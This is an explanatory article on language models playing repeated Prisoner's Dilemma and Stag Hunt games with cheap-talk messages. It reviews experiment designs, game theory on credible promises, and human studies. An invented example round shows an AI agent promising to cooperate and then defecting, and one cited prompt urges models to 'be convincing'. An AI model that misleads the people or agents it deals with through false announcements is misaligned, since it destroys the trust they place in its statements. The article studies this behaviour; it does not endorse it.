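# Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt games between language models that can talk before they move

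## The two games and how language models play and talk

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. In both, two players each pick one of two moves without seeing the other's pick, and the two moves together determine how many points each player gets. Social scientists and biologists have long used the games as simple models of cooperation. More recently, researchers have had large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, play them. In some of these experiments, two models play several rounds and can write to each other in ordinary language before every move.

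Such messages are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't bind the players or change the payoffs. A player can promise to cooperate and then defect, with no penalty for the lie. If these messages change how two models play over repeated rounds, it is hard to tell why, because an LLM computes its next output from all the text it receives, including the messages. A message might change the next move because it carries information about the other player's intentions, or simply because it changes the words in the prompt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) treats these as separate hypotheses.

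Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, observe that LLM agents increasingly take over tasks such as negotiation and pricing. One firm's buying agent may then face another firm's selling agent, built by a different developer. Neither can look inside the other's model, so each has to rely on the other's past behavior and what it says it will do next. It therefore matters whether those statements are reliable.

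### Temptation and confidence

Four letters stand for the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T is what a player gets for defecting against a partner who cooperates, R is what each gets when both cooperate, P is what each gets when both defect, and S is what a player gets for cooperating alone. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. With the common values 5, 3, 1 and 0 it looks like this (the row player's points come first in each cell):

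| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting therefore earns more in a single round whatever the partner does, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3. Even a perfectly believable promise from the partner to cooperate does not remove the temptation to defect, because defecting against a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3. Over several rounds, the players would also do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily, since each would average 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

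In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either of them can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag is the cooperative move and hunting hare takes the place of defecting. The letters keep their meaning, but the order changes to R > T ≥ P > S:

| Stag Hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In Stag Hunt, the best move depends on what the partner does. If the partner hunts stag, a player earns 5 by hunting stag and 3 by hunting hare. If the partner hunts hare, stag earns 0 and hare earns 1. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains nothing by betraying a partner who cooperates. But a player who doubts that the partner will hunt stag has good reason to hunt hare, even though both would prefer to hunt stag together.

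Stag Hunt experiments use different payoffs, which change how confident a player must be that its partner will hunt stag, so their results need to be compared with care. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. With the payoffs above, stag earns 5p on average and hare earns 3p + (1 − p), so stag has the higher average payoff when p exceeds one third. Buscemi and colleagues set R, T, P and S at 4, 3, 2 and 0, which raises the threshold to two thirds. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) uses a four-player version. Each model gets 10 if all four choose stag, a stag hunter gets 0 if anyone chooses hare, and a hare hunter always gets 3 (so T equals P). Stag then has the higher average payoff when the chance that all three partners hunt stag exceeds 0.3. If the partners choose independently and are equally likely to hunt stag, each must do so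 with a probability above about 67 per cent.

Buscemi and colleagues give the payoffs in their Prisoner's Dilemma as penalties, so lower numbers are better for the players. Each player receives 1 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives 5. The order of preference is the same as in the standard game, although the raw figures look reversed.

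### One round, step by step

An LLM takes in and returns text, and by itself it retains nothing between calls. To make it a player, experimenters write a program that sends it the text it needs at each step and reads its answers. Lorè and colleagues publish their procedure in enough detail to follow call by call.

The program first sends a system prompt, which contains the instructions for the whole conversation. The prompt describes the setting (in the plainest version, a strategic interaction between two numbered agents), the goal of scoring as many points as possible, the two available actions, labeled A and B, and the points for each pair of actions, written out as sentences. When the experiment includes messages, the prompt also includes a warning that they are not binding and that the other agent may not follow through. From the second round on, each round starts with a report of both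 actions in the previous round, the points earned and the running total. The program then asks the first model for a message of one short sentence, followed by the second model, and delivers the messages only after both models have written theirs. It then asks for an action, which the model should answer with a single letter. The program calculates the points, updates both histories and starts the next round.

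Models do not always answer with a single letter. The program accepts a bare A or B, and otherwise takes the first A or B that stands alone as a word, so it would record a reply beginning "A safer choice would be B" as A. If it finds neither letter, it records B and logs an error. Because B is the defecting move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, garbled answers could be counted as defections, so Lorè and colleagues excluded the affected games (39 of 19,200) from their main analysis. Cooperation was always labeled A, and A always came first, which makes it hard to separate a preference for cooperating from a preference for the letter.

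Experimenters usually sample a model's answer at random, so the same prompt can produce A one time and B another. A single game therefore shows very little about how a model tends to play. Lorè and colleagues ran 100 games for every combination of model, game and setting, with and without messages.

The following invented round uses the same sequence. Two agents have played three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both have cooperated each time by choosing A, so each has 9 points. The program reports this and asks for messages. Agent 1 writes, "A has worked for both of us, so I will choose A again." Agent 2, which has not yet received that message, writes, "I am staying with A this round." The program delivers both messages and asks for actions. Agent 1 chooses A and Agent 2 chooses B. Agent 1 stays at 9 points, Agent 2 moves up to 14, and both agents' histories include this round when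 round 5 begins. Agent 2 made an announcement, which is a stated intention to take a particular action in the coming round, and then took a different action. We cannot tell from this record whether Agent 2 already planned to defect when it wrote its message or changed its mind after reading Agent 1's.

### Where the experiments differ

Almost every step in that sequence involves a decision by the experimenters, and later results turn on these decisions. Three groups decided as follows:

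| Design choice | Lorè and colleagues | Buscemi and colleagues (2026) | Madmoun and Lahlou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | One short sentence | Free text, or ten numbers | One word |
| Order of writing | Neither sees the other's message first | Second writer sees the first message | Nobody sees the others' words first |
| When players talk | Every round | Every round | Every round |
| Number of rounds | Ten, undisclosed | One or ten, disclosed | Ten in the prompt, disclosed |
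| Presentation | No name, six settings | A story of an arrest or a hunt | "Stag Hunt", by name |
| Private planning | None | None | Written reasoning before each word and each move |
| Models in a game | Two copies of one model | Two copies of one model, with assigned personalities | Four different models, or two pairs of related ones |

A single word can do little more than name a move, while a sentence can add a reason or a condition, and a longer exchange allows bargaining. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma of *Skill Issue* (2026), a study of whether LLM skills hold up across languages, players exchange free-form messages over several turns before each decision. Even one message can be long. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, the average English message in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was about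 500 to 680 characters, depending on the model and on whether it knew the number of rounds.

The instructions about a message's content probably matter as much as its length. Lorè and colleagues ask their models not to disclose their chosen action in the message, so both sentences in the invented round would have broken the rules. Their experiment is better suited to measuring the effect of general expressions of intent than the effect of announcements. In their 2026 experiment, Buscemi and colleagues ask for a message in character and add "Be convincing", which encourages the models to persuade and perhaps to mislead.

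The order of writing determines whether the players can reach an agreement within a round. When both write without seeing the other's message, neither can reply until the next round. When the second agent reads the first message before writing, it can accept or refuse a proposal in the same round. But in the 2026 design the same agent always writes first, and Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge the resulting asymmetry as a limitation.

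Experimenters could also allow talk only once, before a supergame (one complete repeated game against one partner). The opening message would then have to cover every round. Talk in every round lets players threaten, apologise or renew a promise, and it creates a record of what they said that can be compared with what they did. The sample prompt in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (2025) contains such a record. In the first round, one player proposes mutual cooperation and then defects, and the agent choosing its second move has both the proposal and the defection in its history.

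The horizon is the number of rounds. Players may know it, not know it, or know only the chance that the game continues. It matters because nobody can retaliate after the last round, and players who know which round is last can anticipate this. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros gave a termination probability in the prompt, while Buscemi and colleagues (2025) ran their games both with the number of rounds disclosed and with it withheld. Papers sometimes report the horizon inconsistently. For example, Madmoun and Lahlou list three rounds in their rules for the Stag Hunt, but their prompt template gives ten.

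The wording of the goal in a prompt can distort the game more than vagueness about the number of rounds. In the 2026 Prisoner's Dilemma template of Buscemi and colleagues, only the final round's penalty applies, so the first nine of the ten rounds matter only if they influence the tenth. In *Skill Issue*, the player with the higher total score wins. Taken literally, this rule gives two players who always cooperate a tie, the same result as if both always defected, which removes most of the reason to cooperate. A model that defects under such a rule may be following its instructions.

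Naming the game raises another problem, since the training text of any large model almost certainly contains many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Buscemi and colleagues suspected in 2025 that familiarity with the classic games explains why models in their default settings cooperate so consistently in them. One precaution is to give the moves neutral labels, such as Blue and Yellow in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), an experiment without messages. Madmoun and Lahlou's prompt instead names the game and describes the stag outcome as the best collective one and the hare as safe and low-risk, which gives the model a good part of the analysis. Even when the name is hidden, a model may well recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma from its usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

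In private planning, an agent writes a plan before it acts, and the other players do not see it. The plan can help distinguish a change of mind from an intention to deceive, but it may not reflect what causes the action, and asking for it can steer the agent. Madmoun and Lahlou prompt their models to consider which word would "convince others to coordinate with me for my benefit", and later to ask whether the other players' words are a trick. Because the prompt raises the possibility of a trick, a suspicious plan written in reply is weak evidence that the model is suspicious.

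The last choice is whether all players run the same model (a homogeneous group) or not (a heterogeneous group). Homogeneous pairs are simpler to run and interpret, but two copies of one model, given nearly identical prompts, may make the same move for reasons unrelated to talk. Homogeneous pairs also poorly represent a buyer's agent and a seller's agent from different developers. Of the three experiments in the table, only Madmoun and Lahlou's puts different models in the same game.

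## What game theory says talk can change

Game theorists usually assume that every player wants as many points as possible and expects the others to want the same. Their main tool is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. One round of the Prisoner's Dilemma has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect. One round of the Stag Hunt has two that involve no random choice, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Cheap talk doesn't change the payoffs, so it can affect such players only by changing what they expect each other to do.

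### A single Prisoner's Dilemma

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, judge a stated intention by two properties. It is self-committing if a speaker who thinks the listener believes it has reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants, and Susan says she is going to the second one. If she thinks Roberto believes her, she wants to go there because she expects him to be there. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe her, because they would miss each other. Her message has both properties, so Roberto can safely believe it.

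Now suppose Susan and Roberto share a project and each chooses high or low effort. Both get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Susan promises to work hard and asks Roberto to do the same. Her promise is not self-signalling, because she wants him to work hard whatever she plans to do. It is also not self-committing, because she still earns more by slacking if he believes her. Roberto would slack even if he believed her. Players should therefore defect as often with talk as without it.

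Farrell and Rabin mention two exceptions to this result. Real prisoners might threaten each other with violence, which would change the payoffs. And people who play for moderate stakes often behave as if they want to cooperate when the other player does, so for them the game is closer to a Stag Hunt. Whether training has given language models a similar tendency is an empirical question that the prompt's instruction to score points does not settle.

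Players may also ignore messages in games where talk could help. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to write anything meaningful, and the listener then has no reason to start paying attention. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd when the players share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language models trained on human text presumably share enough language to do the same. Still, an experiment in which messages have no effect would not contradict equilibrium theory.

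### When another round may follow

A promise to cooperate is worth more if the players may meet again. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one. The expected number of rounds, including the current one, is 1/(1 − δ), or five when δ is 0.8.

The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* uses the grim strategy, also called grim trigger, to show how repetition can support cooperation. A player cooperates in the first round and continues until someone defects, then defects in every later round. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. A player who always cooperates can expect

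R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once. The partner then defects for good, so the best the player can do is defect as well and collect P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threat to defect forever is credible as long as the players don't renegotiate, because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too.

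With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.5, the game lasts two rounds on average, and steady cooperation and immediate defection both earn an average of 6 points against a grim-trigger partner. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), an experiment in which people play a chatbot, uses payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, which give a threshold of 7/20, or 0.35. It sets δ at 0.8, so against a grim-trigger partner steady cooperation earns 150 points on average and immediate defection earns 105.

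S does not appear in the condition, because the derivation takes the partner's cooperation for granted. A player who is unsure of the partner has to consider the chance of cooperating alone. The table gives the expected points for the row player when δ is 0.8 and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Play grim trigger | 15 | 4 |
| Always defect | 9 | 5 |

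These numbers are ordered as in a Stag Hunt. Grim trigger is better if the partner also plays it, and permanent defection is better if the partner always defects. Grim trigger is worth trying if the player believes there is at least a one-in-seven chance that the partner will play it too. At δ = 0.6 the required chance rises to one half, and at 0.5 the player would need to be certain. The same promise should therefore have less effect as the continuation probability falls towards the threshold, although cooperation remains an equilibrium down to that threshold.

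Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation, since permanent mutual defection and many other patterns of play are also equilibria. With the payoffs of Anwar and Georgalos, a continuation probability above about 0.57 also allows strategies that sometimes forgive a lone defection. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that virtually any play observed in a finite stretch of an endlessly repeated game is consistent with equilibrium. Ten rounds between two models therefore cannot show by themselves whether the players are in equilibrium. Talk can help the players settle on one equilibrium, for instance when one writes, "I will cooperate as long as you do."

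That offer is self-committing when δ is high enough, but it is not self-signalling. Farrell and Rabin make this point about two firms that agree to restrict output. A firm that means to cheat still wants its rival to hold back for a while. They allow an exception if cheating would bring a punishment much worse than never having cooperated. That cannot happen in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who keeps defecting always gets at least P. A player determined to defect earns 5 instead of 1 in the first round by inviting cooperation, and loses nothing later.

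### The last round and second chances

If both players know that the game has ten rounds, backward induction predicts that they will defect in every round. No later round can punish defection in round ten, so both defect then, whatever they have promised. Since no choice in round nine can affect what happens in round ten, both defect in round nine too, and so on back to round one. This reasoning requires each player to be confident that the other reasons this way. A player who thinks the partner may cooperate until late in the game can have good reason to cooperate for a while.

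Backward induction does not rule out cooperation in the Stag Hunt, because hunting stag together is an equilibrium of the last round. It does rule out cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, so what researchers tell the models about the game's length matters. If they state a continuation probability, they can check whether it is high enough for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. When a prompt leaves out the number of rounds, as in the experiments of Lorè and colleagues, whether cooperation can be sustained depends on how long the model expects the game to last, which the experimenters do not control.

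Talk between rounds can also weaken the threat of punishment. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, grim trigger leaves each player with 1 point a round after a defection, when both could get 3 by cooperating again. The defector can propose a fresh start, and the other player has a reason to accept. But if both foresee this, the threat no longer deters defection. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) shows that in many games the prospect of such renegotiation limits how much cooperation players can sustain.

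Farrell had conjectured that only permanent defection would survive renegotiation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* disproves this with punishments that benefit the punisher. In a simple version, a player who defects must then cooperate for one round while the other player defects, after which both return to cooperation. The punisher gets 5 points in that round instead of 3, so they have no reason to cancel it. The original defector gains 2 points at first but loses 3 in the next round, so defecting is not worthwhile if the continuation probability δ is at least two thirds. Refusing to cooperate in the punishment round gains the defector 1 point but loses them 3 in the following round, so they will accept the punishment if δ is above one third. This strategy requires a higher δ than grim trigger, but the players would not agree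 to cancel the punishment if they talked again.

Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, find that almost any two-player game has an efficient equilibrium of this kind if it repeats without end and the players are patient enough. (They use a weak form of the concept, which requires only that the players never both prefer another continuation of the same equilibrium.) Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions. These results don't guarantee that players will find the right penance in practice. Two models that write to each other every round may apologise and start again without penance, and a player who goes unpunished for one defection can try another.

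### Is it safe to believe "stag"?

The Stag Hunt has a cooperative equilibrium even in a single round, so all that a player needs is enough confidence in the partner. If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, stag earns pR + (1 − p)S on average and hare earns pT + (1 − p)P. Stag is the better choice when

p > (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)].

When both players hunt stag, each earns more than when both hunt hare, so stag is payoff-dominant. In a symmetric two-player game, stag is also risk-dominant, or safer under uncertainty, if the threshold is below one half, because a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either move then prefers stag. Lorè and colleagues use R = 5, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which give a threshold of one third, so stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Buscemi and colleagues use a Stag Hunt with a threshold of two thirds. Coordinating on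 stag is harder there because hare is risk-dominant and an undecided player needs persuading.

Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player version requires about as much confidence in each partner, roughly a 0.67 probability of choosing stag if the partners choose independently. If each partner independently chose stag half the time, all three would do so only one time in eight, and stag would earn 1.25 points on average. If the partners always made the same choice, a probability of just over 0.3 that they choose stag would be enough. Public messages could therefore help by making the partners' choices match, even if they did little to make the average partner more willing to hunt stag.

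Farrell holds that a player should believe a self-committing announcement, such as "I will hunt stag". Robert Aumann objected in 1990 that this announcement isn't self-signalling. In Aumann's game, as described in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), two stag hunters get 9 each and two hare hunters get 7 each. If only one hunts hare, that player gets 8 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A player who plans to hunt hare therefore has a motive to say "stag", because they get 8 instead of 7 if the partner hunts stag. In Aumann's words, an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". Hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the partner's probability of hunting stag is above seven eighths, so a listener who doubts the message has good reason to hunt hare.

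The same motive exists in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, where a hare hunter earns 3 instead of 1 by luring the partner to stag. But players need less persuading there, because stag is already the safer choice. Charness cites Andreas Blume's result that one-sided talk can be effective and stable when hare does not risk-dominate the outcome both players prefer.

Farrell and Rabin accept the logic of Aumann's objection but suspect that talk will do "a good deal" to bring the hunters together. Aumann asks whether a speaker who plans to hunt hare would want to lie, but Charness gives a reason for a speaker to tell the truth when she says she will hunt stag. If she expects the listener to believe her, she earns 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting hare. Both lines of reasoning are consistent, and which applies depends on whether she expects to be believed. Game theorists disagreed about this. John Harsanyi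 had treated both payoff dominance and risk dominance as relevant, but after reflecting on Aumann's argument he decided to use risk dominance alone.

Farrell also suggested in 1988 that the order of decisions matters. He found Aumann's objection compelling when a player chooses a move before writing a message. If the message comes first, the player has not yet chosen a move to hide, and the outcome is less clear. Charness later tested this order with people. In most experiments with language models, the model writes its message first and gives its action in a later call, which matches the case Farrell was more hopeful about. Private planning can change that, because a model may write down its move before it writes its message.

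Formal work supports each side under different assumptions. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, builds the players' shared knowledge of a language into the game and agrees with Aumann that a message from one player must also be self-signalling to guarantee coordination. This leaves open that talk might help most of the time even without a guarantee. Jamison, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, lets players exchange messages without limit and assumes little about which ones are credible. In his model, meaningful talk leads to an equilibrium, and to an efficient one if the players also choose their messages well. Heller and Kuzmics (2020), in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, call an equilibrium communication-proof if another chance to talk would not let the players move together to a better one. In the ordinary Stag Hunt, this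 condition rules out hunting hare together, since both players would rather switch to stag.

Aumann's objection does not apply to the four-player version, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and gains nothing by writing "stag". If it cares only about its own points, it has no reason to prefer lying or honesty. A model that wants to outscore the others might still lie, since the lie would hurt anyone who believed it. Listeners should therefore find "stag" more credible than in the two-player games, though not completely so. If a player truthfully writes "hare" and the others believe it, hunting stag is worthless to them, and all four should hunt hare.

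### Hidden dispositions and longer conversations

So far the players have talked only about their intentions, but a player may also know something its partner does not. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) study an informed sender who advises a receiver with similar but not identical interests. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth.

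Vagueness can keep a message honest. Farrell and Rabin imagine an applicant who wants her employer to slightly overestimate her ability. Suppose ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she always wants the employer to overestimate it by 0.1. An exact report would be worthless, since she would inflate it and the employer would discount it. But suppose she can only say "low", for an ability below 0.3, or "high". The employer's best estimates are then 0.15 and 0.65. An applicant with an ability of exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is midway between the two, so she has no preference between the words. Anyone below 0.3 prefers to say "low", and anyone above it prefers "high". If she wanted an overestimate of 0.25 or more, even two categories would fail and the employer would learn nothing from her message. A message can therefore reveal more when the two sides'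 interests are closer.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, both players know the payoffs, so the main thing they can hide is their own disposition, such as a personality that the experimenters assigned. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, talk reveals little about disposition, because selfish and cooperative players both want their partner to cooperate and so would both describe themselves as cooperative. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about a job applicant who wants the better-paid job regardless of her ability.

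Aumann and Hart prove in *Long Cheap Talk* (2003) that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message in two-player games where one side is better informed. Farrell and Rabin report a related bound that Matthew Rabin had obtained earlier for long exchanges about intentions. With enough talk, each player's expected payoff in every plausible equilibrium is at least what that player would get in the other player's favourite Nash equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, both players have the same favourite, so long talk should lead them to choose stag. This does not refute Aumann's objection, because the result depends on which equilibria count as plausible. Talk cannot improve the outcome of a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

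### Predictions to test

Lorè and colleagues note that cheap-talk theory does not fix what to expect from language models. For players who do maximise points, it implies the following:

| Situation | Expected without talk | What talk could change |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | Defection | Nothing |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, ten rounds known to both | Defection throughout | Nothing |
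| Prisoner's Dilemma, continuation probability above (T − R)/(T − P) | Anything from steady defection to steady cooperation | More cooperation, from the first round |
| Stag Hunt with 5, 3, 1, 0 | Mostly stag | Little |
| Stag Hunt with 4, 3, 2, 0 | Often hare | More stag if Farrell is right, nothing if Aumann is |
| Four-player Stag Hunt with a sure 3 for hare | Often hare | More stag, unless someone credibly says "hare" |

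If models cooperate more after talking in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, or in the known last round of a longer one, they are not simply maximising points. They may treat promises as binding, or continue whatever the conversation in the prompt makes likely. Another way to test whether models only maximise points is to vary the continuation probability. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, players who do so cannot sustain steady cooperation below 0.5, but they could still agree to take turns defecting if the probability is at least 0.25. At 0.2 they cannot sustain even that, so talk should have no effect, while at 0.8 it could have a large one. When players can see each other's moves, Anwar and Georgalos expect one conversation before the supergame to provide most of the benefit of talking, because there is no uncertainty about past moves for later messages to resolve.

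Experimenters could test Aumann's objection by setting T equal to P in the 5, 3, 1, 0 Stag Hunt, which would remove the hare hunter's motive to lie. Lowering T to 1 would do this, but it would also reduce how confident a player must be that their partner will hunt stag from one third to one fifth, making stag more attractive with or without messages. Setting both T and P to 5/3 keeps the threshold at one third. If saying "stag" then persuaded more partners than before, the motive to lie was probably why it had persuaded fewer in the original game.

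## Experiments in which people talk before they play

Players who only maximise points should defect in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma whether or not they can talk, but people often cooperate. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from games in which each person gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, which are the closer comparison for language models. In games with several rounds, Balliet found no significant difference between the effects of talking beforehand and talking during the game.

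*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) draws on six decades of experiments with Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, in which group members choose how much to contribute to a shared fund. *Supplementary Information for Institutions and Cooperation* puts the average effect of communication on cooperation at 0.46, based on 191 comparisons within 76 studies. The effect varies widely between studies, with a 95 per cent prediction interval (the range in which the effect in a new study should fall) of −0.69 to 1.62. If the effects follow a normal distribution, talk would lower cooperation in roughly one new study in five. A single experiment in which messages have no effect would therefore not be unusual, even with people.

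Jin and colleagues use (R − P)/(T − S) to measure how closely the players' interests agree. This ratio is 0.4 when T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Talk helped more when the ratio was low and the players' interests conflicted more. Cheap-talk theory would suggest the opposite, since messages should be more credible when interests are closer. Talk may have helped less in the milder games because people already cooperate more in them, which leaves less room for improvement.

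### Why talk helps people

In the Stag Hunt, talk only has to make the players confident enough in each other. *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross, 1992) used a version in which the safe move paid the same whatever the partner did. Without messages, pairs mostly settled on the safe outcome. When both players could announce a move, they nearly always reached the better outcome, but announcements from only one player worked less reliably. A player who gets no reply can't tell whether the partner believed the message.

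That game gave players no motive to lie, so it did not test Aumann's objection. Charness tested it with payoffs that gave speakers a motive to lie. One-way messages were effective when the speaker wrote before choosing a move, and less effective when the speaker had already chosen. This fits Farrell's view that the order of message and choice matters.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people also need some reason to keep their word. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied a one-off game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then keep more money or share the gains. When the second player could send a message first, promises increased both trust and cooperation. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by people's desire to avoid the guilt of letting down someone whose expectations they have raised.

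Conversation can also help people judge how cooperative their partner is. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, found that face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. They attribute roughly 74 per cent of the increase to people recognising how cooperative their partner was and acting on it. Promises also mattered, but less. It is uncertain how well people can do this in a short written exchange, though Balliet's lower figure for written messages suggests that they do it less well than face to face.

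### Chat in a noisy game with no fixed end

*Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) studied chat in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Participants played seven supergames, each with a new partner, and each round was followed by another with probability 0.8. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 37, 30, 17 and 0. Points depended on a signal of each player's move, which was wrong one time in ten. Someone who cooperated with a cooperator therefore got 30 points nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 27.

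Some participants could not chat, some chatted once before each supergame, and some chatted before every round. Anwar and Georgalos calculated cooperation rates from the original data for the treatments in which both players saw the same signals. People cooperated in 26 per cent of rounds without chat, 79 per cent with one chat before the supergame and 90 per cent with chat before every round.

In the first chat, players can agree to cooperate before either has seen the other move. The most important messages were explicit proposals of mutual cooperation. Later chats also help when noise makes a player's cooperation look like a defection, because the player can explain and the pair can fix their agreement if it didn't cover this case. When participants could chat every round, nearly all of them followed strategies that were slow to punish a defection and willing to cooperate again afterwards.

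Chat before the game can have an initial effect this large even without noise. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2023 experiment by Andres in which players could see each other's moves. Chat raised cooperation by 48 or 57 points, depending on the payoff for cooperating while the other player defected.

### People playing GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos kept the payoffs, the seven supergames and the continuation probability of Dvorak and Fehrler but removed the noise. They recruited 234 people, of whom 180 played OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 54 played each other. Those who played the model knew it was an AI chatbot. The model started each supergame with no memory of earlier ones, much as a new human partner would know nothing about them.

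Of the three groups that played the model, one could not chat, one had three minutes to chat before each supergame, and one had two minutes before every round. The people playing each other had 40 seconds before every round, because they did not have to wait for a chatbot's replies. The supergame lengths were the same for every participant and added up to 30 rounds. At the end, the program drew one supergame at random and paid 8 pence for each point scored in it, plus a £5 fee. Participants earned £14.89 on average.

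| Partner and chat | People | Participant cooperated | Both cooperated | Both, supergames 1–3 | Both, supergames 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% | 34% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat per supergame | 72 | 84% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 54 | 85% | 83% | 83% | 82% |
| Another person, chat every round | 54 | 76% | 69% | 65% | 70% |

One chat raised individual cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one point. The difference was already present in the first round of a supergame, when 58 per cent of people cooperated without chat and 92 per cent did after one chat. In the first three supergames, the rate at which both players cooperated was about 48 points higher with chat every round than without chat. The difference fell to 30 points in the last three, because people who could not chat had learned to cooperate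 more.

Anwar and Georgalos suggest that later chats added nothing because cooperation with the model rarely needed repair. The model cooperated in at least 89 per cent of first rounds in every supergame of every treatment. The absence of noise may matter as much, since players had no false signals to explain. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because they did not run a human treatment with one chat per supergame.

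People cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the model than with another person, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three supergames. Earlier experiments had found that people cooperate less with machines, a pattern psychologists call the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of it when people could chat.

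The two groups that chatted with the model played in Lancaster, while the group without chat and the human pairs played in Birmingham, because the experimenters had run out of Lancaster volunteers. The two universities have similar students, and a difference between them is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap. It could more easily explain the 8-point gap, as could the shorter chats between people.

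### Which strategies people used

To estimate the participants' strategies, Anwar and Georgalos assumed that each person followed one of six simple rules, with occasional mistakes, and calculated which mix of rules made the observed choices most likely. The six were grim trigger, the two unconditional rules and three others. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Win-stay, lose-shift keeps its move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. The last rule punishes a defection for two rounds.

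| Estimated share of people | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, every round | Person, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

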